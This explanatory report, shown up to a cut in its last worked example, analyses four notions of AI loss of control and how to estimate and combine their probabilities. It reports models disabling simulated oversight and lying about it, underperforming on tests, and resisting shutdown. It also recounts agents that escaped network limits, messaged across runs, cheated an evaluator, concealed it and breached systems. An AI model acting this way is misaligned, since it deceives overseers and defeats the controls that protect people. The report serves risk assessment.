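# Separate likelihoods for different kinds of AI loss of control, and the problem of overlap

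## What are the four notions of losing control, and what does it take to put a probability on one?

In AI safety research and policy, loss of control is an umbrella term for situations in which humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop AI systems. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it. Today it mostly concerns general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and software agents that can take on a wide range of tasks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that California's Senate Bill 53, which is now law, lists loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report. They also describe a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios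 are.

The term "loss of control" covers at least four things. AI systems might take power away from people (takeover). They might get past or mislead the people and mechanisms meant to control them (active evasion). Human checks on AI might weaken until they stop working (oversight erosion). Or people might rely on AI so heavily that they no longer check it, or cannot manage without it (over-reliance). An expert asked for "the probability of loss of control" may give an answer about any one of these.

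### Four notions

Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes. For example, a very capable system might copy itself out of a developer's laboratory, earn or steal enough money and computing power to keep running, work its way into power grids and banks, and use its hold on them to stop any government from switching it off. Nobody has seen anything like this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between three forms a takeover might take. In the first, the only one that looks much like a coup, AI systems exercise power over humans directly. In the second, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In the third, they come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

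Active evasion happens when an AI system acts to avoid, defeat or mislead the people or mechanisms meant to control it. Researchers have observed such behaviour, at least in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which some models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would bring restrictions. The news outlet Rudaw reported that a panel of scientists advising the United Nations also found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down. An instruction to succeed at all costs makes such behaviour more likely, and the models in the laboratory cases typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

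Oversight erosion means that human checks on AI weaken over time until they no longer work, whether or not any AI system resists them. For example, a benefits agency might bring in software to decide claims. In the first year, officials read every decision. By the third year they read one in twenty, and by the sixth they approve decisions in batches because there are too many and the reasons are too hard to follow. Nobody chose to give up oversight, and the software never resisted it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that oversight can fail because decisions become too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful review, or because people trust the system and nobody requires them to check it. It adds that competition pushes companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. AI developers are also worth watching, because *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI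 Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, notes that they are automating oversight internally, using AI systems to supervise other AI systems.

Over-reliance means that people or institutions depend on AI so heavily that they stop checking it or cannot do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects some evidence of movement towards each. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, or when they held favourable attitudes to AI. In a clinical study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Neither result is close to the level of dependence at which a hospital would have to close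 if its software failed.

The four notions are different kinds of thing. Takeover is an outcome, since on a given date AI systems either hold decisive power or do not. Evasion is a behaviour, which a system can show any number of times, with or without success. If a laboratory instance counts, the probability of evasion is already 1, and the remaining questions are how often it happens outside the laboratory and whether it works. Erosion is a process with no natural moment of completion, so it is hard to name the year in which the benefits agency lost its oversight. Over-reliance is a condition that comes in degrees, like debt; nearly everyone has some, and the argument is about how much is too much. One possible future can contain all four, so adding up four separate probabilities risks counting the same future more than once.

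### How the main definitions divide the ground

Official definitions divide loss of control differently. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 national governments, applies the term to scenarios in which nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and people have "no clear path to regaining control". It separates active loss of control, in which systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions and stop exercising meaningful oversight. It divides the active kind further by whether somebody designed or instructed the system to behave that way. For example, a single person could, in principle, tell a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later orders.

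Of the four notions, evasion and most takeover scenarios are active, while erosion and over-reliance are mainly passive. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* discusses likelihood only for active loss of control. The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control covers only active scenarios, and a footnote refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy for passive ones. The 2026 edition also changed the definition so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", which includes disasters that are extremely costly to reverse but still reversible. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the earlier wording left it unclear whether those counted.

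*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the phrase about having no clear path back, and its single definition includes both passively ceding control and systems undermining control measures to pursue their own goals. It also allows for loss of control through slow, systemic change, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Speed is a separate distinction. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) record a contrast in the literature between "decisive" loss of control, an overt and quick takeover, and "accumulative" loss of control, in which threats and weaknesses build up until some event triggers the loss.

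The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the broadest of the main definitions. The Code is a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It treats loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks and describes it as the risk from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A loss need not last or do much damage to fit this description. All of the possible origins the Code lists, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking, concern the model rather than the habits of the people who use it.

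The same incident can count as a loss of control under one definition but not another. In a case that Stix and colleagues discuss, an AI coding system deleted a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This was a loss of control under the Code, because users could not reliably direct the system, but not under the 2025 *Safety Report* definition, because regaining control was simple. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover even more cases, because its definition includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming".

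Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity instead of setting a single threshold. Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. To build the scale, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate economic damage. They set the upper limit of deviation at $1.4 billion. This figure adjusts for inflation the $1 billion loss at which a 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

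The scale sorts events by severity and persistence but gives no likelihoods, and the method makes them hard to add. The least costly of the 12 scenarios causes about $30 billion in damage, so all 12 lie above the deviation line and the lowest band has no example. For lack of better data, the same damage estimate is used for both severity and persistence. The graph therefore has no proper place for permanent events that cause little economic damage, and a slow loss of oversight might well be one, at least for its first decade. The study excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain.

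| Source | What counts as loss of control | Main division | The wiped database |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025 edition) | Systems outside anyone's control, with no clear path back | Active or passive | Does not count |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The same, with recovery extremely costly or impossible | Active scenarios; passive ones mostly elsewhere | Does not count |
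| European Commission (Code of Practice) | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None | Counts |
| Stix and colleagues | A range of events, by severity and persistence | Deviation, bounded, strict | Fits "deviation" |

### Event, threshold, horizon, scenario

To put a probability on an event, we have to define it clearly enough that a later observer could tell whether it happened. "Humans lose control of AI" is too vague, partly because it doesn't specify which humans. Chin and colleagues argue that control always depends on who holds it and at what level, so it is never simply present or absent. For example, a hospital ward can lose control of its own triage while the hospital's management keeps control of the ward. One group can also be in control of a situation that another group has lost control of. They add that enough disruption can make people lose control without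 any AI system gaining it. A usable definition therefore has to specify who would lose control, and over what.

The next requirement is a threshold, which matters most for notions that come in degrees, such as over-reliance. By 2035, the staff of at least one hospital somewhere will almost certainly have stopped checking what their diagnostic software tells them. An expert who agrees with that could reasonably see only a remote chance that most critical infrastructure will be unable to run without AI by the same date. The two estimates differ because the thresholds differ, while the expert's beliefs about AI stay the same.

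The choice of threshold alone can move a probability from almost zero to almost one. Suppose a country has 1,000 operators of critical infrastructure, including hospitals, and each independently has a 1% chance of becoming unable to work without AI by 2035. The chance that at least one becomes dependent is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. The expected number is ten, and the chance that more than half become dependent is practically zero. If all 1,000 instead buy from one supplier, so that either all become dependent or none does, both probabilities are 1% and the choice between these thresholds makes no difference. An expert therefore has to consider shared suppliers to answer the question properly.

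The third requirement is a time horizon. The *International AI Safety Report* ties the likelihood of active loss of control to "a given timeframe". A steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years and about 40% over fifty, so two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of four may agree about the yearly risk if one estimate covers ten years and the other fifty. There is also no particular reason to expect the yearly risk to stay steady when capabilities are changing quickly, so dividing a fifty-year estimate by ten doesn't reliably give a five-year one.

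Last, the estimate needs a policy scenario, meaning an assumption about what governments and companies will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for active loss of control. Systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. The third condition is a human choice, and the first also depends partly on human choices, because better safeguards raise the level of capability a system would need. Two experts who agree on every technical point might give estimates of 2% and 20% because one expects strict licensing and the other expects a race between companies. Unless they state their scenarios, the reader cannot tell whether they disagree about AI or about politics. A high estimate could also frighten governments into acting, which would help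 make the estimate wrong.

With all four in place, a question about over-reliance might read, "What is the probability that, by the end of 2035 and with the laws of December 2026 unchanged, more than half of a country's operators of critical infrastructure could not keep working for a week without AI?" The wording is clumsy, but it is specific enough that two people who answer differently really do disagree. The question is still hard to answer well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes loss-of-control assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

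### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

Once there are several well-defined events, there are several probabilities to ask for, and they are easy to mix up. Imagine 100 equally likely ways in which the next ten years could go. In 30 of them, human oversight erodes past some agreed threshold. In 20 of them, an AI system evades control and does serious damage. In 12 of them both things happen. (The numbers are invented.)

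The marginal probability of an event is its probability regardless of whether the others occur, which is 30% for erosion and 20% for evasion. The joint probability is the probability that both occur, here 12%. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. Erosion occurs in 30 of the 100 futures, and evasion also occurs in 12 of those 30, so the probability of evasion given erosion is 40%. In symbols, P(evasion | erosion) = P(evasion and erosion) / P(erosion) = 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40.

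If the two events were unrelated, the joint probability would be 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. In the example it is 12%, which would make sense if weak checks are easier to evade. Statisticians call two events dependent when the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. An expert who reports only the marginal probabilities, 30% and 20%, has not said whether the two dangers tend to occur together or apart.

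The direction of a conditional probability also matters. The probability of evasion given erosion is 40%, but the probability of erosion given evasion is 12 out of 20, or 60%. An official deciding whether to pay for more human reviewers needs to know how much more often systems evade control when checks are weak, and so would compare the 40% with the rate in futures where the checks hold, which is 8 in 70, or about 11%. An investigator who has just discovered a serious evasion and wonders whether oversight had already failed needs the 60%. A policy scenario such as "if present laws stay as they are" is also a condition, and a probability that assumes it may be a poor guide if the laws change.

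## What do current scientific assessments say about the likelihood of loss of control?

The main international assessments of AI either describe the likelihood of loss of control in words rather than numbers or do not estimate it. Their judgements are mostly about active loss of control, which includes evasion and most takeover scenarios. They also contain a good deal of evidence about oversight erosion and over-reliance, but most of it is about what is happening now.

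### Two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*

In January 2025, the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described three groups of experts, who considered loss of control implausible, likely, or a modest-likelihood risk. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes only two groups. One considers such scenarios implausible, and the other considers them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention", given how severe they could be.

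The new wording no longer has a separate group for people who think loss of control is likely. An expert who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 60% can both belong to the second group, as long as the 1% expert thinks that chance of permanent disaster is worth preparing for. The wording therefore reflects experts' priorities more than their probability estimates. It also gives no time horizon.

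Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about capabilities, propensities and deployment, the three conditions for active loss of control. The sceptics they cite argue either that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. People who rely on monitoring assume that human checks will keep working, so their estimate for takeover depends on an implicit estimate for oversight erosion. If they came to expect erosion, they would have to raise their estimate for takeover too.

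The chapter states more firmly that, as of December 2025, when its evidence ends, AI systems lacked the capabilities that loss of control would require. Agents failed on longer tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. But the length of tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it more than triples in a year, so a judgement about the systems of late 2025 is a weak guide to those of late 2026.

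The chapter on human autonomy reports measurements relevant to over-reliance. OpenAI found that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. A study of 666 people linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores on a self-assessment of critical thinking. These figures describe people today. Using them to estimate the probability that a country's hospitals will be unable to operate without AI in 2035 would require a model of how dependence spreads through institutions and how hard it is to reverse.

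The assessment does include forecasts of AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that collects and studies expert predictions. On loss of control, it lists the lack of detailed threat modelling and "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence.

### The UN Panel and the Singapore Consensus

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. Two senior advisers to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the Panel, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent evidence.

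In its section on security, the Panel lists loss of control among the prominent risks from misaligned AI, along with bias, deception by AI systems and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). It gives no likelihood for any of these risks there, but it does say that keeping AI agents controllable as their capabilities expand is an unsolved problem.

The report discusses the other notions in scattered places. On over-reliance, it describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but underperformed in a later assessment. The Panel also notes that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. Until somebody does, forecasts that oversight will erode will be hard to check against what happens.

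The report's economics section contains an example of a more developed forecast. The Panel cites a large survey about total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its labour and capital. The median economist's overall forecast was that US productivity would grow by about 1.2% a year up to 2030, rising to 1.9% to 2.0% a year if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained even when the experts assumed the same scenario, which suggests that they differed mainly over how the economy would absorb AI, and much less over how fast AI would advance. This could not have been seen from a single overall figure from each expert. The section on security has no comparable exercise for loss of control.

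When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced the report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, whether on its own or through malicious users. This is compatible with almost any probability of harm above zero. The statement also covers misuse, so even if it included a probability, that would not be the probability of loss of control alone.

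By September the Panel could examine a real incident in its thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026). The incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. From May to July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the limits on their network access and passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. These agents broke into systems that people were using, whereas most of the evasion described in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* took place in laboratory simulations.

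The Panel gives no probability or date for severe loss of control. It adds that stopping the agents this time does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. According to the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident arguably met that definition while it lasted. If so, loss of control in this broad sense has already happened, and a forecast of the severe kind would need a threshold for severity.

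In the same press release, Bengio says that the three conditions for active loss of control were all present in this real system. So the combination is possible, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it occurs. An assessor would also need to know how many comparable agents ran without such an incident, and how many other incidents went unnoticed or unreported. The Panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

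The 2025 and 2026 versions of the Singapore Consensus are research agendas. They set out what researchers should study, including how to assess loss of control, but give no likelihood estimate of their own. The 2026 definition combines passive and active loss of control, so a probability based on it would be the probability of at least one of the two. Readers could not work out from that figure how likely each one was.

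### Grading the evidence instead

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, avoid probabilities altogether. They ask how good the evidence is that AI systems have the properties that would make loss of control possible. From published accounts of how it might happen, they draw eight such properties:

- agency, the ability to plan and act autonomously;
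- autonomous replication, the ability to create and maintain copies of itself;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it astray elsewhere;
- persuasion;
- reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the way its performance is scored;
- self-preservation, meaning resistance to shutdown;
- situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including whether it is undergoing a test;
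- strategic deception.

They then grade 19 empirical studies on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure, content validity is whether it covers all the important aspects of that property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Some studies bear on more than one property, so there are 25 assessments in all. Three authors independently scored each kind of validity in each assessment as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote.

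Fixed rules turn the scores into a verdict. A single "insufficient" makes a study's evidence speculative, whatever it found. If most of the scores are cautionary, the evidence makes the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether the finding supports the property or counts against it. If most are reasonable, the evidence makes it highly plausible or highly implausible. The overall verdict on each property then comes from weighing its studies against each other. For autonomous replication, one study pointed towards the capability and another of similar quality pointed against it, so the verdict was "speculative".

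Of the 25 assessments, 16 were "weakly plausible", four "speculative", four "weakly implausible" and one "highly implausible". Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible overall, while autonomous replication and situational awareness were rated weakly implausible. The overall rating for loss of control itself was also "weakly plausible".

Uuk and colleagues state that this phrase, which is easy to misread as "unlikely", describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. A blurred scan, for example, is weak evidence of a tumour even when the patient very probably has one. An expert could accept every grade in the study and still put the probability of loss of control at 1% or at 50%, depending on how much weight they give the theoretical arguments, which the study does not grade.

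The grades also depend on what kinds of experiment are possible. No study in the set achieved high external validity, and the paper argues that responsible researchers may never achieve it for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication, for example, would involve letting a system escape. The scoring rules reduce the effect of this limit, because two reasonable scores out of three are enough for a "highly" verdict. The only study to get such a verdict found evidence against situational awareness, and its score for external validity was only cautionary.

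Grades for situational awareness are also the most sensitive to the standard of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models are starting to demonstrate it reliably in experiments. Uuk and colleagues are more sceptical, because a model that seems to recognise a test may only have memorised a public benchmark from its training data. Their verdict moved to "highly implausible" when they scored the studies more strictly, and could become "weakly plausible" under generous scoring. They searched for studies up to August 2025 and assessed models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the evidence for all their verdicts predates the OpenAI incident by about a year.

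There are reasons to doubt the direction of the verdicts as well as their strength. The studies were chosen partly for their influence, and striking demonstrations of dangerous behaviour attract more attention than null results. The paper argues that this bias works against its conclusion, since even a set tilted towards positive findings yields only weak plausibility. That is a good defence of the claim that the evidence is weak, but it does little to support the claim that the evidence points towards danger, because a tilted set would point that way regardless. All three scorers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and they had access to the same AI-generated critiques of the studies.

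The study has two larger gaps as a basis for separate likelihoods. It covers active loss of control only where nobody intended it and the system seeks power. It also leaves out passive loss of control and delegated control, in which a system acts on its estimate of what people would approve of. It therefore does not grade oversight erosion or over-reliance.

Uuk and colleagues also do not model how the eight properties combine. Suppose each had a 50% chance of being present in some future system. If they were independent, the chance of finding all eight together would be 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. If a single advance in capability brought all eight at once, the chance would be 50%. Neither figure would be the probability of loss of control, because Uuk and colleagues treat the properties as necessary contributors and do not know whether all eight together would be sufficient.

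### One company's judgement and an outside review

AI companies also assess their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to mid-July. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on the report, it addresses three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

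Ten months earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Without numbers, readers cannot tell how much higher "low" is than "very low", or whether the change reflects greater danger or less certainty.

In addition to its overall rating, Anthropic rates different kinds of misalignment separately. It considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. It rates the expected harm as low for both known misalignment and severe, undetected misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It also considers the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment low. Readers cannot add or rank these ratings, because "very unlikely" describes a probability, while expected harm combines probability with severity.

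The "very unlikely" verdict rests on four narrower claims, none stronger than "unlikely". One draws on experience with earlier Anthropic models, and another on the company's alignment tests of its current models. Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are at least partly independent. But a model that can tell when it is being tested might mislead its developers on several pieces of evidence at once. Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

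METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

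Any forecast depends on why the risk is low. If training and safeguards work, the risk could stay low as models improve, but if it is low because models are not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, it should rise with the next generation unless something else changes. An assessment that gave the probability of catastrophe conditional on a level of capability would make this disagreement explicit.

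Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

METR had much more access to non-public data for its November assessment of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low here too, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Misalignment and automated research are now each rated "low". A future in which a misaligned model takes over AI research and sabotages it could fall under both, so readers can't work out the combined risk from the two ratings.

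### Separate definitions, separate likelihoods

The documents generally distinguish more kinds of loss of control in their definitions than in their judgments of likelihood. Uuk and colleagues and Anthropic give separate judgments, but for properties of AI systems and kinds of misalignment. None of the statements in the table gives separate likelihoods for takeover, active evasion, oversight erosion and over-reliance.

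| Document | Are the notions separate in the definitions? | Are they separate in the likelihood statements? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025 edition) | Yes, active and passive | No; one verbal statement, for active only |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026 edition) | Yes, active and passive | No; one verbal statement, for active only |
| UN Panel, *Preliminary Report*, security section | Partly; deception and loss of control are separate items | No likelihood given |
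| UN Panel, thematic brief | No; one definition | No likelihood given |
| Singapore Consensus | No; one definition covers active and passive | No likelihood given |
| Uuk and colleagues | Yes, but they assess only active, unintended loss of control | Separate grades of evidence for eight properties; no probabilities |
| Anthropic | By kind of misalignment | Separate verbal ratings by kind, and an overall "low" |

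## How do the four notions overlap, and how far wrong can adding them go?

If an assessment gave separate likelihoods for takeover, active evasion, oversight erosion and over-reliance, many readers would add them to get the overall chance that something goes wrong. The total would be too high if some possible futures fell under more than one heading. That can happen when one event fits two definitions, one notion includes another, or one outcome makes another more likely.

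### One event under two headings

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 was a case of active evasion, since the agents got around limits on their access and tried to hide their cheating. It was also a failure of human oversight. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognise the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

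This incident belongs on both a list of evasions and a list of oversight failures. Anyone who added the two lists to get the number of loss-of-control incidents in 2026 would count it twice, and a forecast based on that total would start from too high a rate. The total depends too on what counts as one incident. Axios reports that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account at another service. Counting by victim, with OpenAI itself included, gives at least four incidents.

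It is less clear that the oversight failure was a case of erosion, in which checks weaken over time. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. So the checks may have been missing from the start. But checks can also become inadequate by staying the same while the systems improve. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes from the incident that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

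Outside experts also emphasised different aspects of the incident. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who described it as a wake-up call about both loss of control and the security of AI companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute stressed that the test environment was never truly sealed off.

Public health researchers have a similar problem when they estimate the share of cases of a disease that would disappear if nobody had a particular risk factor, as they often do. A heart patient who smokes, eats badly and rarely exercises might have avoided the disease by changing any one of these habits, and so can count towards several shares. As *The societal cost of modifiable risk factors in Singapore* explains, the shares for one disease can therefore add up to more than 100%. Each share still correctly describes what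 would happen if that factor alone were removed. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a different measure, which divides the cases among classes of causes so that the shares sum to 100%.

The same thing happens when people ask what would have prevented the OpenAI incident. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If either change would have been enough, each could claim 100% of the credit. (The monitoring would have helped only if somebody had acted on the alert, and in June somebody saw an alert and let the evaluation run.)

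### One notion inside another

AI systems could hardly take decisive power against human wishes without getting past some of the people and mechanisms meant to stop them. If every takeover involves evasion, the probability that at least one of the two happens is the probability of evasion. With takeover at 5% and evasion at 20%, the probability of at least one is 20%, because the 20% already includes the 5%.

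Nesting also gives a way to check an expert's answers. If takeover always involves evasion, it cannot be more likely than evasion. An expert who gives 10% for takeover and 5% for evasion has either made a mistake or has a narrower kind of evasion in mind.

In practice the nesting is probably not perfect. In one form of takeover that Bales distinguishes, AI systems come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future. This could happen without any system deceiving or resisting people, if they handed over one decision after another and later found they couldn't take them back. If one takeover in five happened this way, takeover would add one percentage point to the 20%.

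Severity scales can also create nested events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) places each event in one of three grades: deviation, bounded or strict. Probabilities for the worst grade that an event reaches can be added safely. But if an assessment gives one probability for "at least bounded" loss of control and another for "strict", both figures include every strict event.

### One notion making another more likely

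Over-reliance can weaken oversight, because people may hand over decisions that become too complex for them to review. Weak oversight makes evasion more likely to succeed. Uuk and colleagues note that sufficient safety measures might keep even a misaligned system under control.

A list of risks that includes both causes and their effects therefore tends to count some futures twice. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) finds this mixture in the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts AI risks by cause and by domain, because some of the domains, such as AI system failures and limitations, can also be regarded as causes. Barrett and colleagues describe a related disagreement among researchers over whether loss of control is itself a harm or a hazardous state that may lead to harm. When over-reliance eventually leads to takeover, a list that contains both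 will count that future under each.

Two notions can also overlap because they share a cause. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives examples from engineering: a fire, a flood or a manufacturing fault can disable several components at once, and such common causes often matter more than random failures of single parts. For AI, a commercial race might make customers more dependent and also leave developers less time for checks. The overlap could be as large as if over-reliance had eroded oversight, but reducing over-reliance would then do little to improve oversight.

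Nobody has measured how strongly the four notions depend on each other, but researchers have measured this for failures of AI agents that work together, and the dependence can be very strong. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, and scored the results by fixed rules. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which either failed. Adding their two failure rates would therefore give 1.9 times the true rate of at least one failure. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the dependence, but choosing one from a different company made no further significant difference.

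These were failures to follow the rules of a task, so we can't infer from them how often evasion and erosion would coincide. They are more relevant to companies that use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, because a supervisor built on the same model as the system it supervises may miss that system's mistakes.

Dependence can also be negative. After the incident, OpenAI began requiring that models' reasoning be monitored whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An early, visible evasion may therefore make later erosion less likely, at least for a while.

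### The probability of at least one

For two events A and B, the probability of at least one is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The sum of the first two terms counts the futures in which both events happen twice, so the last term subtracts them once. With three events, subtracting the overlap of each pair removes the futures in which all three happen once too often, and the formula has to put them back:

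P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C).

Mathematicians call this method inclusion–exclusion. With four events, it adds the four single probabilities, subtracts the probabilities of the six pairs, adds back those of the four triples, and subtracts the probability that all four events occur. An assessment that publishes only the four single probabilities leaves out the other eleven numbers.

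Even without those numbers, the answer has limits. The probability of at least one event can't be lower than the largest single probability, because every future in which that event happens counts. It also can't be higher than the sum of the single probabilities, because overlap only ever reduces the total, or higher than 100%:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ the smaller of the sum and 1.

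These are known as the Fréchet bounds. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) describes them as the best possible when only the individual probabilities are known. Narrowing the range therefore requires some information about the overlaps.

### An invented example

An assessment might give the following probabilities, all for the same ten years. These probabilities and the overlaps given later are invented, and the overlaps differ slightly from those in the earlier example about evasion and erosion.

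- Takeover: 5%
- Active evasion: 20%
- Oversight erosion: 30%
- Over-reliance: 40%

Every takeover involves evasion.

Adding the four probabilities gives 5 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 95%. This sum is the expected number of events, 0.95, not the probability that at least one will happen. In 100 equally likely futures there would be 95 events in total, with several in some futures and none in others.

A more careful reader might treat the four as independent. The chance that none of them happens is then the product of the chances that each one doesn't:

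0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.319.

Assuming independence, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.319, or about 68%. But that assumption contradicts the description of the example, because it implies that only 20% of takeovers would involve evasion.

The Fréchet bounds give a range for the probability that at least one of the four happens, without assuming independence. The lower bound is the largest single probability, 40%. The four probabilities add up to 95%, but every takeover is also a case of evasion, so takeover's 5% is already counted and the upper bound is 20 + 30 + 40 = 90%.

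To get a single answer we need the overlaps. Suppose they are as follows:

- Evasion and erosion: 13%
- Evasion and over-reliance: 15%
- Erosion and over-reliance: 24%
- All three: 13%

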